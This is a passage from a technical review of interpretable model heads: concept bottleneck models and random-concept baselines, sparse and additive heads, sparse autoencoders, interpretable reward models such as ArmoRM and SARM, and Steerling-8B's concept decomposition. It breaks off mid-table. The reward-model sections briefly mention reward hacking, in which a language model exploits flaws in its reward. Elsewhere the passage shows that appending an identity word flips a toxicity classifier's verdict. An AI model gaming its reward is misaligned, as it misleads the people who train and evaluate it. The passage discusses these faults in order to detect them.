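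The two scores determine the original features exactly. Half their sum is $(3+1)/2 = 2$, and half their difference is $(3-1)/2 = 1$. The head doesn't need to recover the features first. With a weight of 1 on "whiskers" and 3 on "fur", it gets $3 + 3 = 6$, and the same weights reproduce the original "cat" score for every other image. The explanation would mention only whiskers and fur, although the head is doing the old calculation in a different form. The calculation would work equally well if the developer had called the two scores "wheels" and "rust".

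Real backbones have hundreds or thousands of features, but these features are often related to one another, so fewer scores are needed to recover them. If the second feature in the example were always half the first, the sum alone would be enough, because a sum of 3 could come only from 2 and 1. Schmalwasser and colleagues make this argument general. Suppose that the feature lists $a$ always lie in a flat subspace with $m$ dimensions, and let the columns of the matrix $U$ describe that subspace. If $P$ is the matrix of random concept vectors, the scores are $c = Pa$, and the head can recover the features as

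$$a = U(PU)^{+}c,$$

where $^{+}$ marks a generalised inverse. This works with probability 1 whenever the number of concepts is at least $m$. A linear head can then apply the original classifier's weights to the recovered features, all in one matrix.

Srivastava and colleagues had already proved a related result that doesn't assume a subspace. For $k$ random concepts and $d$ features, the best linear head reproduces an original class score with an expected squared error of at most

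$$\lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w \rVert^2,$$

where $w$ holds the original weights and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. With 512 features, 256 random concepts halve this limit and 512 bring it to zero. Schmalwasser and colleagues' contribution is that far fewer may be enough when $m$ is much smaller than $d$.

The features of a real network probably don't lie in a perfectly flat subspace. If they lie on a curved surface, a similar result holds, but it takes more random vectors and the head may have to be nonlinear. When Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a linear decoder to rebuild the backbone's features from random scores, its error fell steadily as they added vectors, which fits the argument. But the argument only establishes what a head *can* do with enough scores, and doesn't prove that a head trained on accurate concept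 scores makes no use of their meaning.

### The linearity problem

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe the same weakness algebraically. If a matrix $W_c$ turns the features $f(x)$ into concept scores and a matrix $W_f$ turns those into class scores, the prediction is $W_f W_c f(x)$. The product $W_f W_c$ is a single matrix $W$, so the model computes $W f(x)$, like an ordinary linear classifier on the backbone.

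One test used random strings such as "hboxpfschan" as the concepts in a bottleneck. SAIL, a network that compares images with text much as CLIP does, rated how well each image matched each string, and the projection learned to predict these ratings. Accuracy was above 85% on 100 ImageNet classes. Terms from Wikipedia's page on Roman law worked as well. The test used 2,500 random strings, more than the 2,048 features of the ResNet-50 backbone.

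Two linear steps collapse into one even if every score between them is accurate, so the algebra doesn't make the names wrong. It means only that the model's predictions look the same whether the names are right or wrong.

Tapli and colleagues address this by giving the projection two layers with a ReLU between them, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The model is then no longer a single matrix, and the choice of concepts starts to matter. On the 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy was roughly 25 points lower with irrelevant concepts than with relevant ones. But the relevant concepts gave about 85%, so the irrelevant ones must still have reached about 60% on a task where guessing gives 1%. The ReLU makes accuracy more sensitive to the concept list, but accuracy still doesn't test whether the concept names are meaningful.

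The 85% also depends on training the head to imitate an opaque linear classifier that uses the same features. This raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.5%, compared with 91.3% for the opaque classifier itself. Training by imitation rewards the head for extracting whatever information helps it match the opaque classifier, whether or not the concept names describe it. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that these models still need testing for leakage.

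They also propose a check that developers can run before training. It uses entropy to measure how evenly the ratings are spread over the 100 highest-rated concepts for an image. An even spread would give 4.61. On the ImageNet classes, GPT-3's concepts averaged 3.66, Roman law concepts 4.50 and random strings 4.57, so the measure easily distinguishes GPT-3's list from the other two. On birds, the gap was much smaller, with 4.31 for human-chosen attributes and 4.49 for Roman law. A low value suggests that a list suits the images, but because the check is run before training, it can't show what the trained units respond to.

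### When the true concepts are known

Schmalwasser and colleagues could measure the units directly on Elements because its creators generated the images from known concepts. Each image in their task shows one object with a colour, a shape and a texture, such as a red striped square, and the model must classify the object as one of 36 kinds.

Two heads received the same concept scores. One was an ordinary trained head, which can adapt to whatever the scores contain. The other applied the true rule from concepts to classes, so it could succeed only if each score measured the concept it was named after, such as "red". Guessing the class gives an accuracy of 0.028.

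Some of the projections that produced the concept scores were trained on correctly labelled concept images, from the task or from elsewhere. The others were trained on task images with labels that software had supplied or that the researchers had deliberately corrupted.

| Source of the concept scores | Concept accuracy | Trained head | True-rule head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept images from the task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
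| Images of several objects that all share the concept | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Images of several objects, at least one with the concept | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Concept images from a different domain, such as abstract patterns | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Labels from CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Labels from DINOv3, a newer image model | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
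| Labels from Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The trained head was almost perfect in every case, so its accuracy doesn't show how these models differ. The true-rule head did barely better than guessing with Grounding DINO's labels.

A hypothetical example shows how both results can hold for the same scores. If training had swapped two units, so that "red" responded to blue objects and "blue" to red ones, a trained head would give "red" a positive weight for blue squares and classify them correctly. The true rule, applied to the same scores, would classify every blue square as red. Someone reading the trained head's weights would notice something odd, because a high "red" score would count as evidence for a blue square. If each unit mixes many features, the weights may not reveal the problem.

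Concept accuracy can also be misleading. Grounding DINO's model got 85% of the concept values right, more than CLIP's or DINOv3's, but its true-rule head did far worse. Each object has only one colour, one shape and one texture, so most concepts are absent from any image, and a unit that nearly always outputs "absent" will usually be right. On the images in which all objects share a concept, only 70% of the values were right, yet the true-rule head scored 0.99, probably because the scores were in the right order but the cut-off was in the wrong place. Badly scaled scores alone therefore don't make the true-rule head fail.

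### Shifted images and systematic mistakes

Schmalwasser and colleagues trace the failures to two causes. The first, covariate shift, affects models that learn concepts from a separate set of images. A vector that separates striped from plain wallpaper may not separate striped from plain squares, because the backbone represents the two kinds of picture differently even though "striped" means the same thing in both.

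Developers can estimate the shift without any concept labels for the task. They train a simple classifier to tell the concept images from the task images by their backbone features. If its error rate is $\epsilon$, the estimated distance between the two sets is

$$\hat d \approx 2(1 - 2\epsilon).$$

A classifier that only guesses has an error rate of 0.5, which gives a distance of 0, and a perfect classifier gives 2. According to a theorem from research on transferring models between datasets, the concept error on the task is at most the error on the concept images plus half this distance and some further terms. Schmalwasser and colleagues treat those further terms as constant or negligible. On Elements, the distance correlated with the extra error they measured at above 0.9. The correlation was above 0.85 when they compared bird photographs from CUB with Broden, a general collection of concept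 images that post-hoc models often use. A large distance suggests a problem but doesn't prove one, since the two sets may differ only in ways that don't affect the concept.

The second cause affects models that learn from labels produced by software. Suppose 100 photographs in a set show water and 40 of those also show a boat, but the software reports a boat in all 100. The 60 mislabeled photographs all show water, so the "boat" unit learns to detect water. If the 60 mistakes were scattered at random over the whole set, no visible feature would predict them, and the unit would not learn to detect the wrong thing.

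With $\tilde c(x)$ for the software's label, $c^*(x)$ for the true one and $f_j(x)$ for a backbone feature, the exact condition for harmless errors is that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c(x) - c^*(x))\, f_j(x)\big] = 0$$

for every feature $j$. In other words, the errors must be unrelated to anything the backbone encodes.

This is roughly why random errors in 25% of the labels did so little damage. After the flips, the average label is 0.75 for red objects and 0.25 for all others. A unit that learns these averages is less confident than it should be, but it still puts red objects above 0.5 and the rest below. The trained model agreed with its own faulty labels only 75% of the time and with the true concepts 98% of the time, so it had mostly learned to ignore the errors. (Strictly, the flips break the condition, because they pull the labels of red objects down and those of other objects up. They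 do this evenly, however, so the order of the scores survives.)

The software's errors correlated with backbone features on both Elements and CUB. Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest ranking labelling software by the strength of this correlation, but their results give little support for this. Grounding DINO had the lowest average correlation on Elements, at 0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, yet its true-rule head had by far the worst score.

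### Software's labels on photographs

The coloured shapes on a white background in Elements are unlike the photographs Grounding DINO was trained on, so Elements may make it look worse than it is. Debole and colleagues tested the same kinds of model on three other datasets: Shapes3D, which is also synthetic, and two sets of photographs, CelebA (celebrities) and CUB (birds). They gave every model the same human-written list of concepts so that they could compare its scores with human labels.

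For each model, the table lists the F1 score for the label, then a slash, then the average AUC for the concepts. F1 combines the share of the model's detections that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

| Data | Bottleneck with human labels | Label-free | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.52 / 0.24 |
| CelebA | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.98 / 0.32 |
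| CUB | 0.69 / 0.91 | 0.68 / 0.25 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

On CelebA, where the models predicted a person's recorded gender, both models trained on labels generated by software beat the one trained on human labels, despite much worse concept scores. The label-free model also nearly matched the human-label model on Shapes3D and CUB. I would be cautious about the lowest AUC values, because random scores would average 0.5 and I find it hard to see why so many concepts would do worse.

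 The gap between the columns is safer evidence than the absolute figures.

VLG-CBM's concepts on birds are the exception, with an AUC of 0.79. Grounding DINO's labels agreed well with the human labels there. Its detections were correct 97% of the time on average, and it found 90% of the attributes present. On Shapes3D, the figures were 18% and 64%. If the detector searched only for attributes listed for each bird's own species, as in the original VLG-CBM, that would explain much of its success, because CUB's labels are also the same for every bird of a species.

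### Few concepts, checked separately

The reconstruction argument applies only when a concept bottleneck has enough scores to recover the features, so Srivastava and colleagues limit how many concepts the head can use. With an average of five concepts per class, random concepts reached 29.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100, while VLG-CBM reached 65.7%. The gap was much smaller on CUB, at 68.9% against 75.8%, probably because the backbone used there had already learned to separate the same 200 species.

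The limit on weights per class has to apply to the head itself, not just to the weights displayed. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights per class in a label-free model's head, 49.2% of its predictions on birds changed. The same cut changed 0.12% of predictions for a VLG-CBM trained with the limit.

Using a small number of concepts isn't sufficient either. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave VLG-CBM random words as concepts, and on CUB it nearly matched the opaque model with only one or two concepts per prediction. This happened because VLG-CBM's detector, which labels the images, searches for a phrase only in images of the class the phrase belongs to, so the phrase can be labelled "present" only in that class. A unit that learns such a label has practically learned the class, and the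 head can mostly copy the unit's score. Srivastava and colleagues' random vectors could not reveal this fault because they involved no labels.

When De Santis and colleagues had the detector search for every phrase in every image, accuracy fell substantially for both real and random concepts, and the real ones did slightly better when the head used few of them. Their own model takes its concepts from patterns in the backbone's features, which GPT-4.1 names and then labels in a sample of images. With about five concepts per prediction, it reached 73.7% accuracy on CUB, compared with 76.7% for the opaque model. Its units predicted GPT-4.1's labels well, with an average AUC of 90%. De Santis and colleagues caution that this shows the concepts are consistent and learnable but doesn't show that they are correct, because GPT-4.1 supplied both the training and test labels.

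An independent check needs people to label images from the task itself, including images of other classes where the concept might also appear. This brings back some of the labeling that post-hoc models were meant to avoid, but a sample of images may be enough. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) uses a small number of human annotations to refine concepts supplied by software. A dermatologist could check eight skin-lesion concepts, like those of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, one by one. It would also be easy to train a head on eight random vectors for comparison. This would be useful because eight is a small number only if the backbone's features vary in many more directions than that.

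The reconstruction argument does not apply to a bottleneck that passes both checks, because its head has too few scores to rebuild the features and the evidence for its concept names is no longer the model's accuracy. The names can be accurate even with a frozen backbone. On Elements, when the concept images came from the task and had correct labels, every concept score was correct and the true-rule head was as accurate as the trained one.

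## Sparse and additive heads on learned features

The "age" column in a table of patient records has a meaning before anyone trains a model. It comes from birth dates, and a doctor can check a doubtful entry without knowing anything about neural networks. In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) used inputs like this to build a model out of neural networks that a person can still read from end to end.

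Like other additive models, the one from Agarwal and colleagues adds up a baseline and one curve $f_i$ for each column of the table, but it uses a small neural network to produce each curve. For yes-or-no predictions, a standard function turns the total into a probability. In one of the two designs they tried, each network $f_i$ has three hidden layers and about 6,400 weights. That is too many for a person to follow, but each network takes in one number and puts out one number, so a plot of the age network's output for every age from 18 to 100 shows everything it does with age. Agarwal and colleagues call these curves an exact description of how the model computes a prediction.

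Suppose, with invented numbers, that the baseline score for dying in hospital is −2.0. A patient's age of 80 adds 0.9 and her blood pressure subtracts 0.3, so her score is −1.4 and the probability is 20%. If she were 50, and the age curve were −0.4 at that age, her blood pressure term would stay the same, so her score would be −2.7 and the probability 6%.

Treating each column separately can reduce accuracy, though it made little difference on intensive-care records. There, the additive model predicted deaths about as well as an unrestricted network (0.830 against 0.832, where 1 is perfect) and better than logistic regression (0.791). On California house prices, its typical error was 0.562, compared with 0.492 for the unrestricted network. Its curve for longitude jumps near San Francisco and Los Angeles, as expected. But because the model adds up a separate effect for each column, the effect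 of longitude can't depend on latitude, which may explain part of the gap.

Readable terms also make some faults easy to find. When Agarwal and colleagues trained the model on records of whether defendants reoffended, the curve for race gave Black defendants a higher predicted risk than white or Asian defendants. A developer can set that curve to zero after training. Leaving race out of the training data works less well, because correlated columns may absorb its effect and make the bias harder to see.

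### The same curve for feature 1,027

Agarwal and colleagues note that additive models are interpretable only if their input features are. They also suggest applying these models to features that a network has learned from images or speech, but such features are hard to interpret.

An additive head on a ResNet-50 can fit one curve to each of the network's 2,048 features. In the score for "cardinal", the curve for feature 1,027 might be flat up to 0.4 and then climb. This curve is as exact as the one for age, and it shows the reader that values above 0.4 count towards "cardinal". But it doesn't show what in a photograph produces such a value, and unlike age, the feature has no known meaning outside the network. In terms of pixels, the full term is $f_{1027}(g_{1027}(x))$, which can't be plotted because it is a function of the 150,528 numbers in a 224-by-224 colour photograph.

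The terms are also less separate than they look. Changing a patient's age changes one term, but changing a bird's crest could change all 2,048 features at once, so many of the terms the head adds up may reflect the same crest.

### Twenty features per class

A developer who can't say what the features mean can at least reduce how many of them need a meaning. Wong and colleagues, whose crowd workers learned almost nothing from an ordinary last layer, froze the backbone and refitted that layer with a method called the elastic net. It minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on the head's weights $\beta_j$:

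$$\lambda \sum_j \Big[ \alpha\,|\beta_j| + \tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}\,\beta_j^2 \Big], \qquad \alpha = 0.99.$$

Nearly all of the elastic net's penalty comes from the absolute values of the weights, which grow at the same rate however small a weight already is. Consider a single feature with a penalty of 0.10 per unit of weight, ignoring the small squared part. A weight that would be 0.30 without the penalty becomes 0.20. A weight that would be 0.05 becomes exactly zero, because any nonzero weight would add more to the penalty than it would take off the prediction error. A purely squared penalty would shrink that weight but leave the feature in the sum.

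On ImageNet, this left 20 to 30 of the 2,048 features per class and lowered accuracy from 74.0% to 72.2%. The table shows the results when Wong and colleagues limited each head to the ten features with the largest weights for each class, or to the remaining features.

| Head | All features | Ten largest | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |

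Looking only at the ordinary head's ten main features misses much of what it does, because the head is nearly as accurate using just the other 2,038. The sparse head gets almost all of its accuracy from its ten main features.

Wong and colleagues used two existing tools to interpret the features. Feature visualisation synthesises an image that makes a feature's value as large as possible. LIME estimates how much each region of a photograph, or each word of a sentence, contributes to that value. Both are post-hoc explanations, the kind that readable models were supposed to make unnecessary. The resulting explanation therefore gives exact weights for features whose meanings are only estimated.

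The crowd workers picked the right photograph 63.0% of the time with pictures from the sparse head, compared with 35.6% for the ordinary head. However, the study used an adversarially trained backbone, because visualisations of standard networks are often hard to interpret. The sparse model built on that backbone used 39 features per class and classified only 57.7% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 72.2% for the standard sparse model.

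### A word that makes insults look polite

Wong and colleagues wanted these heads mainly for debugging, and their most convincing example is Toxic-BERT, a classifier of abusive comments built on the language model BERT. Researchers already knew that it treated mentions of some groups as a sign of abuse. For each feature in a sparse head, Wong and colleagues collected the 30 words with the strongest average effect. Words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities made up 27% of the words for features that counted towards "toxic". The share was 7.5% for the ordinary head's ten main features, so the bias was much harder to notice.

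They then examined Debiased-BERT, a version that its developers had trained to remove the bias. Identity words had mostly disappeared from the features that counted toward toxicity, but they now made up 43% of the words for features that counted against it. This suggested that adding an identity word to a toxic comment could make the model classify it as non-toxic. Adding "christianity" to the end of toxic comments flipped the prediction to non-toxic 74.4% of the time, and 62.2% of the time when Debiased-BERT used its ordinary head.

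This is better evidence than a plausible picture, because the test changed the comment itself rather than a unit inside the model. The developers would have learned something true and useful without knowing how BERT computes its features. But a list of words can only reveal faults that single words trigger. A feature that responded to sarcasm or word order would produce a list that looked like noise.

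Images gave a similar result. For over 30% of the sparse model's mistakes on ImageNet, setting one feature to zero corrected the prediction. Workers looked at the misclassified photographs next to a visualisation of the main feature for the wrong class, without knowing the true or predicted class. They saw the pattern in 70.7% of the photographs, compared with 16.6% for a randomly chosen feature. So the backbone had usually detected something that people could also see, and the mistake came from how the head used it.

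### Sparse autoencoders

An elastic net can only choose among the features that the backbone already has. If feature 1,027 responds to both feathers and car wheels, no name will fit it, and many researchers believe that networks mix patterns in this way because they learn more patterns than they have features. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small network that rewrites the backbone's features $a$ as a longer list $h$, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds the features from that list:

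$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_E(a-b)+b_E\big), \qquad \hat a = W_D\,h + b.$$

Training minimises $\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j |h_j|$, the error in the rebuilt features plus a charge for every active entry.

Suppose a backbone has two features and represents stripes as (1, 0), water as (0, 1) and fur as (0.6, 0.8). For a photograph of fur, an autoencoder with three units could reconstruct the features exactly as either 0.6 of stripes plus 0.8 of water or 1 of fur. The sparsity penalty is 1.4 for the first and 1 for the second, so training pushes the autoencoder toward the second. The penalty therefore favors a single unit for fur, even though neither backbone feature stood for fur.

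However, this loss does not measure whether people can recognise what the units represent, so experiments have to test whether the units are meaningful. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, scored each of the 65,536 units in an autoencoder on CLIP's image encoder for interpretability and steerability. For interpretability, they compared the unit's values across many images with CLIP's own ratings for 1,197 phrases and recorded how well the best phrase fitted. For steerability, they gave a blank white image to LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP, set the unit to a high value, and asked for one word describing the picture. A unit named "bread" scored well on steerability if LLaVA answered "bread".

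Only 18.84% of the units scored high on both interpretability and steerability, but "high" means above the average of the same autoencoder, so even a very good autoencoder would have many units that scored low. When Kulkarni and colleagues instead used the average steerability of CLIP's original features as the threshold for steering, the share rose to 29.14%. About 38.7% of the units were above average in interpretability and 43.9% in steerability. If the two were unrelated, 17.0% would be above average in both, which is close to the 18.84% they found. A unit with a well-fitting name was therefore hardly more likely than any other to produce what it was named after.

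Steering LLaVA is harder than changing the output of a readable head, because the edited value has to pass through a whole language model, whereas in a weighted sum any unit with a nonzero weight affects the output. But two other findings apply to any head on such units. First, the autoencoder had no unit for between 27% and 45% of the concepts in two lists written for ImageNet, although it was trained on ImageNet. Second, the less interpretable units carried more of the backbone's information, so a developer who keeps only the readable units discards much of it. Among units that steered poorly, removing one with a low interpretability score damaged the rebuilt features about 11 times as much as removing one with a high score. Among units that steered well, the ratio was about 3.

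Kulkarni and colleagues deleted the worst-scoring half of the units and replaced them with about 2,000 units trained to match CLIP's ratings for missing concepts. Averaged over several models, interpretability rose by 32.1% and steerability by 14.5%. Most of this improvement probably comes from the deletion. In the main experiment, the average interpretability score was 0.154 for the full autoencoder, 0.238 for the units that remained after the deletion, and 0.244 with the new units added. Adding the new units hardly changed the average steerability score. Deleting low-scoring units raises the average without improving the remaining ones, although it does leave users with a better list to choose from.

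### Names as hypotheses

De Santis and colleagues, at the Polytechnic University of Milan and MIT, take patterns from a sparse autoencoder and have GPT-4.1 name and label them. To name a unit, they show GPT-4.1 ten images on which the unit has high values, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten on which it does not, some of which look similar. They don't let GPT-4.1 use the name of a class. They then train a new unit to predict GPT-4.1's labels for up to 1,000 images, and fit a sparse head with the solver from Wong and colleagues.

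They discard the original units because the name given to an autoencoder's unit is only a hypothesis about what it responds to, and is hard to confirm. A unit trained on labels for "blue-gray nests" at least has a target that someone can check. The names can also be wrong from the start. Some of the concepts for ordinary moles described skin tone, probably because the highlighting included the skin around the mole and GPT-4.1 gave it too much weight.

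To keep explanations short, De Santis and colleagues count how many concepts it takes to cover 95% of the total contribution to a class, instead of counting weights. A concept's contribution is its score times its weight, ignoring the sign. This count would reveal when most of a head's evidence is spread across hundreds of tiny weights. With an average of five concepts, their model reached 72.2% on ImageNet and 72.8% on skin lesions, compared with 76.2% and 79.4% for the opaque model. In one misdiagnosed lesion, the model had wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", and setting that concept to zero produced the right diagnosis.

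Taking concepts from the backbone makes them easier to predict, but it doesn't guarantee that the model relies on their meaning. In bird classification, when predictions could use ten or more concepts, random words did about as well as the real concept names. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge there is still no systematic way to tell whether a model has learned a concept as intended or through a spurious correlation, because "the concept prediction remains a black-box".

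### A reward made of named scores

Additive heads are also used in training language models. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further to write answers that a second network, the reward model, scores highly. The reward model is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. If it wrongly learns to reward a trait, commonly length, the language model may learn to produce that trait. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, point out that developers could see and correct the problem if the reward came with a breakdown, such as 40% for helpfulness and 60% for length.

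Their reward model, ArmoRM, provides such a breakdown. The backbone is Llama-3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, which stays frozen. It reads the prompt and the answer, and a linear layer turns its last list of features into 19 scores with names such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Training fits these scores to ratings from eight datasets. A second network, the gate, then gives each score a weight. The gate reads the backbone's features for the prompt alone, and its weights are never negative and always add up to 1. With $f$ for the backbone, $g$ for the gate, $x$ for the prompt and $r'$ for the scores after a correction for length, the reward is

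$$R = g(f(x))^{\top} r'.$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are only two scores. Answer A gets 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and answer B gets 0.4 and 0.9. If the prompt is a maths question and the gate's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, A wins by 0.76 to 0.50. If the prompt asks about mixing household chemicals and the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, B wins by 0.80 to 0.34. A reader can check the arithmetic in both cases, but the scores come from a backbone with 8 billion parameters, and the weights come from a gate that has about 6.3 million parameters of its own and uses features from the same backbone.

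In the models described so far, a reader could study the head's weights once and apply them to every input. ArmoRM's weights change with the prompt, so a reader can only find out how much safety counts for a particular prompt, and gets no explanation of why it counts that much. One safeguard is that the gate doesn't take the answer as input, so ArmoRM scores every answer to a given prompt with the same weights and can't adjust them to favour one answer.

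The names are also less distinct than they look. Wang and colleagues found that most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity, so a high score for helpfulness could partly be a score for length. They corrected each score $r_i$ by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score,

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}},$$

and chose $\lambda_i$ so that the correlation between the two was zero on a reference dataset. This removes the bias on average. A corrected score could still reward length in essays and punish it in code, as long as the two effects cancelled out over the dataset.

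ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. The conventional reward model whose backbone it uses scored 83.6, and a model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. Making the model readable evidently didn't reduce its accuracy, but as with image classifiers, accuracy isn't evidence that the names are right.

### Thousands of smaller scores

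Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, object that each named score in such a model is still opaque. Their alternative, SARM, cuts off a Llama-3 model at its middle layer, puts a sparse autoencoder there and computes the reward as a weighted sum of the autoencoder's units. The weights are the same for every prompt, so SARM has no gate to explain. The 8-billion-parameter version has 65,536 units, at most 192 of which are active for any answer. GPT-4o names the units from the texts that activate them.

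This replaces a few broad scores with many narrow ones, but it doesn't remove the unexplained part. While SARM is trained on preferences, the autoencoder stays frozen but the half of Llama beneath it keeps changing, so the autoencoder receives features that differ from those it learned to separate. GPT-4o names the units once this training is finished, so the names at least describe the final model. But a name may leave out what matters most. One unit with a positive weight responds to calculations and programming, and its examples include worked answers to maths problems. A developer can't tell from the name whether the unit distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

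An advantage of SARM is that its sum is exact, because the head reads the autoencoder's units directly. Other researchers attach an autoencoder to a reward model that already exists. *SAFER* (2025) does this to look for units related to safety. *IR³* (2026) first reconstructs a reward function and then writes it as a "scorecard" to detect reward hacking, in which a language model exploits flaws in its reward instead of giving better answers. If the original head has weights $w$ and the autoencoder rebuilds the features as $\sum_i h_i d_i + b$, the reward becomes

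$$w^{\top}\hat a = \sum_i h_i\,(w^{\top} d_i) + w^{\top} b,$$

so each unit has a fixed weight $w^{\top} d_i$. The scorecard is only as accurate as the rebuilt features, and any part of the reward that depends on what the autoencoder failed to rebuild is missing from it.

We can also extend the sum back into the backbone. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running list of numbers, so the final list is a sum over layers, and multiplying it by the head's weights splits the reward into one term per layer component. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, did this for ArmoRM and for Skywork, a reward model with one ordinary linear head. Because of ArmoRM's gate, no single set of weights is correct, and the software averages the 19 scores by default. Nadaf then tested how much each of the 64 components mattered by replacing its output for the better answer with its output for the worse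 one.

The size of a component's term hardly predicted the effect of replacing it. The rank correlation between the two averaged −0.027 for ArmoRM and −0.256 for Skywork, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Each average rests on only three pairs of answers, so the exact values mean little, but the mismatch in individual cases was large. For one pair in Skywork, the largest term, 5.6, came from the last layer, yet replacing components in the last few layers had almost no effect on the reward. Replacing one in the first layer changed it by 30.3.

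Nadaf explains that the early layers feed everything after them, while other components can often compensate for a late one. A layer's term in the sum includes only what the layer adds directly, not its influence on the terms that later layers add. A neural additive model has no such hidden influence, because the network for age never receives blood pressure.

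## Steerling-8B: a concept layer in a language model

A reward model produces one number for a whole answer, while a language model has to score every token (a word or a piece of one) it might write, and its text can be about anything. A readable head for a language model therefore needs a much longer list of concepts than a bird classifier's 112 attributes or ArmoRM's 19 scores. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable AI models, trained a language model with such a list and released it in February 2026 as Steerling-8B.

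The backbone is a transformer, the standard kind of network for language models. Most language models write from left to right, but Steerling-8B starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills them in, beginning wherever it is most confident. For each blank, the backbone produces a hidden state $h$, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model would pass $h$ straight to a linear output layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Steerling-8B first rewrites $h$ as a sum:

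$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon.$$

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), the company's technical report, describes the three parts. The labelled part, $\hat k$, comes from 33,732 named concepts. About 33,600 are subjects, and the rest cover tone, references to demographic groups, and eight categories relevant to AI alignment. The unlabelled part, $\hat u$, comes from another 101,196 concepts whose meaning nobody specifies in advance. The residual, $\varepsilon$, is whatever is left.

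Each labelled concept has an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1, which a small network computes from $h$, and an embedding $K_i$, a learned list of 4,096 numbers. The labelled part is $\hat k = \sum_i k_i K_i$, and the unlabelled part has the same form. Because the output layer is linear, the score of a token $y$ with output weights $W_y$ is a sum of three terms, $L + U + R$, one for each part of $h$:

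$$L = W_y \cdot \hat k, \qquad U = W_y \cdot \hat u, \qquad R = W_y \cdot \varepsilon.$$

The labelled term $L$ splits further into one contribution per concept, $k_i\,(W_y \cdot K_i)$. A reader could see, for example, how much "Mediterranean cuisine" added to the score for "olive". The finished model uses only the 32 most active labelled concepts and the 128 most active unlabelled ones at each position, so there are at most 160 contributions to inspect.

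### Labels for 11 billion passages

Earlier concept-bottleneck language models, such as those in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025), used short lists of concepts for narrow tasks. According to Madsen and colleagues, ChatGPT supplied the concepts in that work for tasks such as judging whether a review is positive or sorting news into world, sport, business and technology. A person could read and check such a list. Guide Labs had 33,732 concepts and more than a trillion tokens of training text to label, too much to do by hand, so it used software for both jobs.

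Mistral Small, a language model, tagged 44 million short passages, or chunks, most about 150 tokens long. Clustering software grouped the 14 million different tags by similarity. The researchers discarded incoherent groups, Mistral Small named the rest, and further rounds merged near-duplicates. A smaller network then learned to assign the resulting concepts to chunks and labelled all 11 billion chunks of the training text.

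Mistral Small also judged the results, on a scale where 2 means a concept is weakly present in a chunk and 3 means it is moderately present. The smaller network's labels for new chunks averaged 2.94, so many of the training labels fit their chunks only loosely.

In a separate study, people saw words that are unusually common in chunks with a given label and rated possible names for the concept from 1 to 5. The software's names averaged 3.98, names that other participants had written averaged 3.50, and names of related but different concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08. This is good evidence that the names suit the labelled text, though it covers only 34 concepts. The study didn't test whether the names suit Steerling-8B's units, because the words came from the labelled chunks, not from what activates the units.

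A label applies to a whole chunk and doesn't mark the tokens that express the concept. Training therefore combines a concept's activations $k_{c,t}$ at all the blanks $t$ in a chunk:

$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t}).$$

If the activations were independent probabilities, this would be the chance that the concept appears at least once. Activations of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2 give $1 - 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. A single activation near 1 is enough to match a label, but so are many weak ones, since 150 blanks with an activation of 0.02 each give 0.95. The model can therefore match the labels without locating a concept at the words that express it.

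### Three parts that always add up

The residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over, $\varepsilon = h - \hat k - \hat u$. Putting this into the sum gives

$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + (h - \hat k - \hat u) = h.$$

The output layer therefore receives exactly the numbers the backbone produced, so every token gets the same score it would have had without the split. As Madsen and colleagues say, the split involves no approximation, but this would be true for any set of directions.

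Suppose that $h$ has only two entries, (3, 1), and that the output weights for the token "goal" are (2, 1), so the token's score is $3 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 7$. The concept "sports" has an activation of 0.9. The table shows the score split first with a trained embedding of (2, 0) for "sports" and then with an arbitrary one of (0, 2).

| Part | Trained embedding | Adds to score | Arbitrary embedding | Adds to score |
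|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sports" | (1.8, 0) | 3.6 | (0, 1.8) | 1.8 |
| Unlabelled concepts | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 |
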